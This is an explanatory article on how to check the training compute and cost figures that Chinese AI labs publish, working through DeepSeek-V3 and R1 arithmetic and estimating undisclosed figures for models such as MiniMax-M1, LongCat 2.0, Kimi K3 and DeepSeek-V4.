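# Training compute and cost figures in Chinese large language model reports

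## How to check a stated training cost, using DeepSeek's figures

Training a large language model takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of running time. Some developers publish how much chip time a model took, and a few also estimate what it cost. The best-known case among Chinese developers is DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou. When it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and technology shares fell. Some people took $5.576 million to be the full cost of building a leading AI model, while others suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost. The figure is narrow in scope, and readers can check most of it with simple arithmetic.

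### What DeepSeek counted

The unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. Different chips do different amounts of computation in an hour, so a total in GPU-hours means little unless the reader knows which chip was used. DeepSeek used the H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on its hardware, describes what Nvidia cut to satisfy the export rules. The links between chips in one server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, and the chip is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. At the lower precisions that matter for training, its peak speed is the same as the H100's.

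DeepSeek divides the hours among three stages of training, and The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* lists the same split. Each figure in the dollar column is the corresponding number of hours multiplied by two.

| Stage | H800 hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
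| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it takes up about 96% of the GPU hours. Context extension is further training that lets the model handle longer documents. Post-training includes later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that shape how the model answers and reasons. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for post-training are very little, equal to about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. One reason is that V3 learned some of its reasoning by training on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, a method called distillation. The table has no row for that model's training.

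The $2 is an assumed rental price, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek paid it. DeepSeek writes of "our own cluster" in the V3 report, but outsiders do not know whether the company owns its chips or rents them, as the Interconnects newsletter piece *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out. The $5.576 million is therefore what the hours would cost at that rental price.

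The figure also covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek said so at the time in the V3 report, which excludes the "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what that part contributes). Research compute is all the computing a lab uses to develop models, including experiments and synthetic data. The final run is only one part of it, "a very narrow portion of the total cost" according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*. Interconnects calls it "deceptive" to price a model from the final run alone, but added a note after publication that the complaint was mostly about how the public had used the number, since DeepSeek had stated the caveat itself.

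### Three steps of arithmetic

The first figure to check is the total number of hours. DeepSeek also reports a rate of 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens and a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens.

180,000 × 14.8 = 2,664,000 hours

Across 2,048 chips, that comes to about 1,301 hours each, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months. The calculated total matches the table exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek probably calculated its total from the rounded rate. Zhao and colleagues provide a better test. They compared two network layouts while training V3 on 2,048 chips and recorded 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take a little over 54 days and 2.667 million GPU-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the figure in the table.

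Next comes the amount of computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. The usual shortcut is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the weights that a model adjusts as it learns. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so it adds another 4. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its parameters are active for each token. Most of its weights sit in 256 blocks called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. Of V3's 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the total instead of the active count would make the answer 18 times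 too high.

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The research group Epoch AI did the same calculation in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) and rounded the result to 3 × 10²⁴.

Dividing the computation by the time gives a speed for each chip, and the speed is what an outsider can judge:

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2,664,000 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second

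An H800 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek got roughly 35% of the peak. This share, called model FLOP utilisation (MFU), counts only the model's own arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic the peak is twice as high, so the share drops to about 17%. DeepSeek trained V3 in a mixture of the two precisions, so neither peak is quite the right one to compare against.

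The factor of 6 leaves out attention, the operation by which the model compares each token with those before it. The compute attention needs per token grows with the length of the text and depends little on the parameter count. Zhao and colleagues put the full compute for training V3 at about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion using the factor of 6. Their figure raises the total by 13%, to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the speed to 385 trillion FLOP per second. This matches the speed they report, as expected, since speed in FLOP per second is just tokens per second multiplied by FLOP per token. Among the other models they compare, the factor of 6 gives a figure that is 19% too low for DeepSeek-V2, almost exact for Meta's Llama 405B and about 10% too high for Alibaba's Qwen 72B. An estimate from 6 × parameters × tokens is therefore accurate to within perhaps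 20%.

Several utilisation figures for V3 are in circulation as a result, and all of them describe the same training at the same pace.

| Arithmetic counted | Peak speed in the denominator | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 16-bit | 35% |
| With attention to earlier tokens only (Zhao and colleagues) | 16-bit | 38.9% |
| With the full attention grid (Zhao and colleagues) | 16-bit | 43.7% |
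| 6 × active parameters | 8-bit | 17% |
| 6 × active parameters (Epoch AI) | 8-bit, slower PCIe card | 23% |

The last row is based on a guess that DeepSeek used the version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster SXM version, so 17% is the better figure for 8-bit arithmetic.

### Why the figure is plausible, and why that is not an audit

A chip's peak speed sets a minimum number of GPU-hours for a training run. V3's pre-training would need about 920,000 GPU-hours at 100% of the 16-bit peak, and about half that at the 8-bit peak. There would be good reason to disbelieve a stated figure near the minimum, but DeepSeek stated 2.66 million GPU-hours.

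Much of the lost speed comes from communication between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between them at nearly every layer. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, one leg of that traffic could take more than 11 days over the slower links between servers, and with the other legs and the backward pass the total could easily exceed the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek limited the delay partly by computing on one batch while another was in transit, and partly by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. Even so, Zhao and colleagues report that communication takes up part of each chip's processing capacity, and that chips sit idle for about 2 seconds of every 20-second training step, waiting for work from one another.

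V3's figure can also be compared with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million H100 GPU-hours, about 11.6 times as many as V3's pre-training. Llama needs nearly ten times as much arithmetic per token, and Meta trained it on slightly more tokens, about 15 trillion, so the two companies got similar speed from each chip.

Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting, and concluded that the stated cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. People doubted the figure partly because of the model's quality. Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute and does clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better algorithms and possibly better data, neither of which would show up in a count of GPU hours.

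These steps test whether DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. Outsiders can confirm the size of the model because the weights are public, and Epoch AI rebuilt most of the parameter count from the published configuration file. DeepSeek is the only source for the number of tokens, the number of chips and the length of the run. If a lab halved only its reported hours, the calculated utilisation would be suspiciously high, near 70%, but if it also halved its reported tokens, the figures would pass every step above. The steps also wouldn't reveal a failed run that a lab had left out, though DeepSeek says it never had to roll V3's training back to an earlier point. An auditor would want the cluster's logs and, for the dollar figure, the invoices.

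### The price of an hour

The dollar total is much softer than the hours, because it moves in step with whatever price one assumes.

| Assumed price per H800 hour | Cost of 2.788 million hours |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | $4.2 million |
| $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| $3.00 | $8.4 million |

Each ten-cent change in the assumed price per GPU-hour changes the total by about $279,000. Only the hours are precise to four digits, so the "$5.576 million" total is less precise than it looks. Readers comparing two labs' dollar figures should first check that both assumed the same price. Comparing hours on the same chip, or FLOP, is safer.

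### The DeepSeek-R1 figure

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. Epoch AI guessed about $1 million on top of V3's cost. The official figure came in September, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper describing the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An updated version of DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the cost, again assuming $2 an hour.

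| Part of the training | H800 hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, a first attempt at R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, which is V3 before its post-training. The model wrote many answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic, and the training rewarded the correct ones. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on examples that included cleaned-up R1-Zero answers, and ran further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's hours belong in the total because its answers went into R1's training data.

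The chip time is easy to confirm. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which gives 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours. (It also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four full days would add some 8,000 GPU-hours, or $16,000.)

Checking the computation is much harder, as Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero shows. In reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating answers, so the cost depends on the number of answers, their length and how busy the chips stay. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers per training step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and named this as its biggest uncertainty. The actual number was 512. R1-Zero's whole training used about a hundred times fewer answers than Epoch AI had assumed, yet it cost only about five times less than the estimated $1 million. Each answer must therefore have cost about twenty times more than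 expected. Either the answers were much longer than the 4,000 tokens Epoch AI took as the average, or the chips ran at a small fraction of their pre-training utilisation, and probably both. Assuming 35% utilisation is reasonable when checking a pre-training claim, but not for this kind of training.

The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3-Base. It has no share of the 2.8 million hours that went into V3, and it also omits the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. Anyone starting from nothing would need both sums:

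$5.576 million + $0.294 million ≈ $5.9 million

R1 branches from V3 before V3's post-training, so the combined total should strictly exclude that stage, but this would lower it by only $10,000. R1's additional training is about 5% of the combined hours.

Many headlines presented the 5% as the whole cost. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* credited the low figure to reinforcement learning, but it was low mainly because the expensive stage had already happened and its cost was in a different table. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. A wire story in CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, reported that DeepSeek "spent" the money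 and called the sum much lower than the figures for US rivals.

The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, says DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000", but the article explains that this comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that V3 was extra, but put its cost at anywhere from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Estimates that high must include research, hardware or staff as well as the final run, so they do not belong in the same sum as R1's $294,000.

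## What other Chinese labs state, and how to estimate what they omit

DeepSeek gave unusually full figures for V3. Other Chinese developers have published some of the same quantities but rarely all of them. Some disclosures are easier to check than others, depending on which figures are missing, and the table starts with the easiest.

| Model | Lab | Date | Chips | Time | Tokens | Stated cost | Stage covered |
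|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | Tsinghua University | Aug 2026 | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 22,514 GPU-hours | 1.4 trillion | $6,900 | Pre-training |
| FLM-101B | Beijing Academy of AI | Sep 2023 | 192 A800s | 21.54 days | 0.31 trillion | $100,000 | Pre-training |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | Oct 2022 | 768 A100s | 60 days of access | 0.4 trillion | — | Pre-training |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | Sep 2023 | 1,024 A800s | Speed only | 2.6 trillion per model | — | Pre-training |
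| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | Jun 2025 | 512 H800s | Three weeks | — | $0.53 million | Reinforcement learning |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | Jun 2026 | Over 50,000 domestic chips | — | Over 35 trillion | — | Pre-training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | — | — | 33 trillion | — | Pre-training |

### Labs that state time or speed

The fullest account comes from a university. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a model of about 2 billion parameters that they trained on RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. They used 24 cards for 10.43 days and 96 cards for another 7.16 days, or about 22,500 GPU-hours, which agrees with the stated total. The stated cost works out to 31 cents per GPU-hour. They also released the data recipe, code and weights, so anyone with about $7,000 could repeat the run, which would be a stronger check than the arithmetic.

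*FLM-101B* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a low headline cost. It describes training a model with 101 billion parameters on a budget of $100,000. Training took 21.54 days on 192 A800s (Nvidia's version of the A100 for China), or about 99,000 GPU-hours. The budget therefore implies about $1 per GPU-hour, half of what DeepSeek assumed for the faster H800.

Most of the saving came from growing the model during training. The team started with a small model and enlarged it twice. Each time, they set the new weights so that the larger model gave the same outputs as the smaller one, then continued training.

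| Size of the model | Tokens | Days | Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 245 billion | 9.63 | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 51 billion | 40 billion | 5.37 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 101 billion | 27 billion | 6.54 | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 312 billion | 21.54 | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP |

The model processed almost four-fifths of the tokens while it had only 16 billion parameters. Processing all of them at full size would have taken 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so growing the model reduced the compute by about 73%. Li and colleagues estimate a 72% saving in time, and their total of 5.3 × 10²² FLOP is within 2% of the one in the table. An estimate based only on the final size and the token count would overstate the compute by a factor of 3.6.

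But the cheaper training produced a weaker model. FLM-101B averaged 43.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 48.1 for GLM-130B, an earlier Chinese model of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25, FLM-101B scored 28.3 and GLM-130B scored 42.6. So $100,000 did not buy a 100-billion-parameter model of ordinary quality, even by 2023 standards.

GLM-130B itself shows how far reserved time can differ from computing time. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, had 768 A100s for 60 days, which is 1.1 million GPU-hours. They report a utilisation of 32.5%. At that speed, their 400 billion tokens would take this long:

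6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

3.1 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (768 chips × 101 trillion FLOP per second) ≈ 46 days

The other two weeks were probably lost partly to interruptions, since the report mentions numerous hardware failures and three late episodes in which training went off course. Averaged over the whole 60 days, utilisation was about 25%. Multiplying chips by calendar days can therefore overstate productive hours, here by about 30%. The report also gives a utilisation of 43.3%, which counts arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory. The report's lower figure is the right one to use with the factor of 6.

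Baichuan, a Beijing company, gave a speed and no duration. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, say that training on 1,024 A800s exceeded 180 trillion FLOP per second. They don't say "per chip", but they must mean it, because 180 trillion for the whole cluster would be less than a thousandth of its peak. The hours for the larger of the two models, with 13 billion parameters, follow from that:

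6 × 13 billion × 2.6 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

2.0 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 180 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 313,000 GPU-hours, or about 13 days on the full cluster

The 7-billion-parameter model would add about 169,000 hours. A speed of 180 trillion operations per second is high, at 58% of an A800's peak, and may reflect only periods when training ran smoothly. Baichuan's chips were shared among many users, and the training software could add or drop machines as the cluster's load changed, so the calendar time may have been much longer than 13 days.

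### MiniMax-M1 and the price of one stage

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that M1, a reasoning model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, cost about $0.53 million for three weeks on 512 H800s.

512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours = 258,048 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that is $516,000. An hourly price slightly above $2, or a run slightly longer than 21 days, would account for the difference, so the stated figure is plausible.

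It covers only reinforcement learning, however. Before that stage the model had already trained on 18.9 trillion tokens, with about 46 billion active parameters:

6 × 45.9 billion × 18.9 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 1.6 times the compute of V3's pre-training. If MiniMax had trained as efficiently as DeepSeek, it would have needed 4.2 million H800 hours, or roughly $8 million at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning would then be about 6% of the combined cost, close to the 5% that R1's extra training added to V3's. The $8 million is a rough guide, partly because the two companies' models handle attention differently. M1 mixes ordinary attention with lightning attention, which needs less compute, as did its predecessor, described in *MiniMax-01* (2025).

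Cheaper chips can also lower the cost of training. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, trained a 300-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model without premium GPUs. Weaker chips save money only if their price falls by a larger percentage than their speed. For example, if a chip runs at half the speed for 40% of the price, training takes twice as many GPU-hours but costs 20% less.

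### Estimating a missing figure

If a lab doesn't report GPU hours, an outsider can still estimate them from the model's active parameters and training tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers gives the compute in FLOP. At V3's pre-training speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 811,000 H800 hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H800 hours at V3's efficiency | At $2 an hour |
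|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4 million |
| Qwen3, largest model | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 million | $8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $16 million |
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion on average | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 million | $16 million |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 18 million | $35 million |

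To make the pre-training runs comparable, the last two columns show what each would have taken on DeepSeek's H800s, whatever chips the lab used. They exclude post-training and research.

The token count is usually the weakest part of an estimate, since only the lab knows it. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses the same formula to estimate other models' compute. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, it assumes the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3, and marks possible larger budgets with dashed arrows. Compute is proportional to tokens, so if Qwen3.5 used twice as many, the estimate would be half the true figure. The report's estimates also cover different training stages for different models, which it warns makes them hard to compare even where the token counts are right.

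### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's omission of these figures for V4 is the most striking, because the lab made them famous. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the design and training method at length and gives the number of tokens for each size, but it does not give the chip-hours, the number of chips or the training cost. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) doesn't include them either, and neither document gives a reason.

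It is also uncertain which chips DeepSeek used. Reuters reported that some of the training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) concludes that Huawei hardware could plausibly have handled much of the post-training, but that there is no evidence so far that it was used for pre-training.

The estimate for V4-Pro works like this:

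6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

9.7 × 811,000 ≈ 7.9 million H800 hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour

The factor of 6 could put the compute estimate off by about 20% in either direction. Utilisation is a larger source of uncertainty. V3 reached about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. V4-Pro would have needed 5.5 million hours at 50% utilisation and 10.9 million at 25%. Combining the extremes of both factors gives 4.4 to 13 million hours, or $9 million to $26 million. The $16 million estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two, not counting uncertainty in the hourly price.

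The V4 report gives mixed evidence about where in that range the true figure lies. A new way of passing information between layers adds 6.7% to the time a pipeline stage takes. Training was also less stable than V3's, and DeepSeek sometimes had to return to an earlier point and turn on a protective method that slowed training by about 20%. It used the method only after problems appeared, and calls the total extra time negligible. But V4's chips can do nearly all their communication while they compute. Communication was one of V3's main bottlenecks, so V4-Pro may have run at a higher utilisation.

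V3's very small post-training cost is a poor guide to V4's. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of these models into one. The report doesn't state the compute used for any of this, and the $16 million excludes it.

By the same method, pre-training V4-Flash took about 2.0 million H800 hours, compared with 2.66 million for V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model beats the base model of V3.2, an updated V3 of the same size, on most benchmarks. The estimate for the two V4 models together is about 9.9 million H800 hours, or $20 million.

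DeepSeek has clearly become less open about compute since 2024, but it is harder to say the same of Chinese labs as a group. Baichuan had already left out its GPU hours in 2023. Both models at the top of the first table came from academic or institute teams for whom low cost was one of the aims, so those teams had more reason to publish their costs than a company with a flagship product does.

### LongCat 2.0 and Kimi K3

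Meituan, best known for food delivery, disclosed more about its hardware than DeepSeek did for V4. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, using over 35 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 33 to 56 billion are active for each token, or about 48 billion on average. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put the training compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the formula gives about the same figure.

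Meituan doesn't name the chip, but it says each had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip. On that basis, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. They assume 30% utilisation, a figure Huawei reported for a different model, and allow for the cluster making progress only 40% to 75% of the time.

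Those 1.7 million chip-days are about 41 million chip-hours, five times the H800 hours listed in the table for the same amount of computation. Comparing chip-hours alone would make Meituan's LongCat look about 15 times as expensive to train as V3, though it took about three times the computation.

Meituan's account is feasible, but it would be hard to disprove if it were false, because the company hasn't published the length of the run, the utilisation it achieved or the time it lost to failures. A false number of hours for V3 could have implied an impossible speed, but LongCat has no stated duration to test, so almost any efficiency would fit.

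Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the leading US models on popular benchmarks at its release, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham borrow LongCat's 35 trillion and arrive at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but their inputs give a slightly lower answer:

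6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

They also describe K3's compute as slightly more than twice LongCat's, which fits 2.2 × 10²⁵ better than 2.4 × 10²⁵. The higher figure would require 38.5 trillion tokens, or some allowance for work the formula leaves out, and they mention neither. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about the token count. The estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ with 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10²⁵ with 50 trillion. Until Moonshot gives a token count, nobody outside the company can be more precise than "roughly 2 × 10²⁵".

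## What the stated figures leave out

People who distrust the Chinese cost figures make three separate complaints: that a figure for the final training run omits most of what a lab spends, that labs trained on more or better chips than they admit, and that they saved money by drawing on other companies' work. Commentators often conflate these complaints, but each could be true without the others. For example, a lab with undisclosed chips might still report the hours of one training run correctly.

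### Costs outside the final run

The largest omission that anyone has tried to estimate is the compute used for experiments. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says his team at the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a post-training method for Tülu 3. Only one of those runs would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. For pre-training, labs usually test ideas in thousands of small runs before they commit to a large one. Lambert estimates that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million to DeepSeek's stated $5.6 million.

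The stated figures also leave out failed runs. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting its software to different chips. ChinaTalk thinks a failed run probably delayed V4 by months. If DeepSeek published a final-run cost for V4, it would not include the cost of that failure.

The stated figures also leave out staff pay. The V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert says their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that one of V3's main innovations, a memory-saving form of attention, took a team several months to develop. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek's hardware, electricity and staff together cost about $500 million a year, though he admits he knows little about business costs in China.

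SemiAnalysis based its cost estimates on how many chips it thought DeepSeek had. In January 2025 it put the total at about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said DeepSeek had ordered many H20s, a weaker version for China. SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. It estimated the total cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

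Those estimates come from a chip-market model that SemiAnalysis sells and does not show in the article, so readers can check them only roughly. Lambert uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the 20,000 H100s and H800s would cost $600 million, which fits the lower figure. The $1.6 billion works out to $32,000 per chip for 50,000 chips, so it probably includes H20s that DeepSeek had ordered but not yet received.

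There is a strong case for DeepSeek's figure despite these omissions. DeepSeek said plainly that it excluded earlier research. The final run is also the part that outsiders can check and compare between labs, and Lambert himself calls it a very useful measure of efficiency. It would be unfair to attribute the cost of the whole fleet to one model, because by SemiAnalysis's account DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and the two companies use them for trading, research, training and running finished models. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours are 1.6% of the roughly 175 million that the 20,000 H100s and H800s would supply in a year.

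Adding the chips' purchase cost to the $5.576 million would count some of the hardware cost twice, because a rental price already includes a share of it. By SemiAnalysis's figures, buying and operating the fleet costs about $51,000 per chip, or $1.45 an hour if each chip runs constantly for an assumed lifetime of four years. Idle time would raise the cost of each useful hour, but DeepSeek's $2 rental rate doesn't look suspiciously low.

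Someone who already had DeepSeek's finished recipe and data could repeat the training run for about $5.6 million. The estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars mostly cover different things, and are closer to the cost of building and running a company that could develop the recipe.

### Final runs as a share of research compute

Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on research compute, so the gap between that spending and the cost of the final training run was long a matter of mostly guesswork. Better evidence came in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their research compute spending in the listing documents. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

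| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 to Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research totals, but the costs of their final runs are estimates. Both figures for OpenAI are Epoch AI's estimates.

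Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the year that began one quarter later, since a lab pays for compute before it releases the model. They took each model's training compute, including post-training, mostly from Epoch AI's database. Where a company released several versions of one base model, they counted the base only once. Then they converted the compute into GPU-hours and the GPU-hours into dollars.

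For most models, the calculation used the H800's peak 16-bit throughput, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. It was run 50,000 times with different values drawn from around those ranges. Each run applied the same price and utilisation assumptions to all of a company's models, so errors in those assumptions would not average out.

The study's estimates have wide error bars. It uses a higher peak speed when a developer says it trained a model in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek does for V3. Without V3's stated hours, the method would put the model's pre-training cost between $2.6 million and $12 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's own figure of $5.3 million. The study also gives inconsistent utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, with 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

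MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough to calculate the model's training compute, and Denain and Wu estimate that the training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. They put the model at about 40% of the company's spending on final training runs, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million implied by the 22.6% share. This may not be a mistake, because the medians of skewed estimates don't necessarily add up to the median of their total.

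Without the Hailuo models, the final training runs' share of MiniMax's total falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is too low for the remaining models, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high. The company disclosed what it paid outside providers for research computing but not what it spent on its own research hardware, which would increase the total.

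All these figures are the final runs' shares of spending, and their shares of computation would be higher. Chips sit idle more often in research, between experiments or after a job fails, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations. For example, if Z.ai's research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 12.3% of the spending but about 22% of the FLOP.

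### Applying the shares to DeepSeek-V3

Dividing V3's $5.576 million by each share gives a rough idea of the research compute behind it.

| Share borrowed from | Final runs' share | Implied research compute for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $25 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $45 million |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $58 million |

Lambert's estimate is somewhat lower. If experiments took two to four times the reported compute, the total including the final run would be $17 million to $28 million. He leaves out other projects that contributed to V3, so the two estimates are reasonably consistent.

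The range of $25 million to $58 million is only an illustration, because a company-wide ratio can't determine the cost of one model. The ratio covers a year of work on many models, including some that the company never released. It also depends on how often a company releases models and how large they are. If a company trained a model twice as large after the same experiments, the final run's share of the total cost would rise, even though the research cost the same.

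Research also carries over from one model to the next. V3 uses a memory-saving attention design that DeepSeek introduced in V2, and R1 reused all of V3's pre-training. An accountant could charge the cost of developing the attention design to V2, split it among all three models, or spread it over every later model that uses it. There is no single correct choice, and each would give V3 a different cost.

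The comparison also assumes that MiniMax trained less efficiently than DeepSeek. The middle of the assumed pre-training range is about 23% utilisation, measured against the 16-bit peak for most of MiniMax's models, compared with 35% for V3. If MiniMax had matched DeepSeek's efficiency, its final runs would have cost about a third less, and their share of its total would have been nearer 15%. V3's implied total would then be about $37 million instead of $25 million. None of these figures includes salaries.

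### Undisclosed and restricted chips

People began to suspect DeepSeek of hiding some of its hardware with V3 and R1. SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's hardware included 10,000 H100s, which US rules don't allow Nvidia to sell to China. Tom's Hardware reports several investigations into whether DeepSeek obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. SemiAnalysis also suggested that DeepSeek left the compute out of the original R1 paper because the number would show that it had more chips than people thought. The figures DeepSeek published in September 2025 make that guess look less likely. They describe 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster it had already disclosed for V3, though they too come only from DeepSeek.

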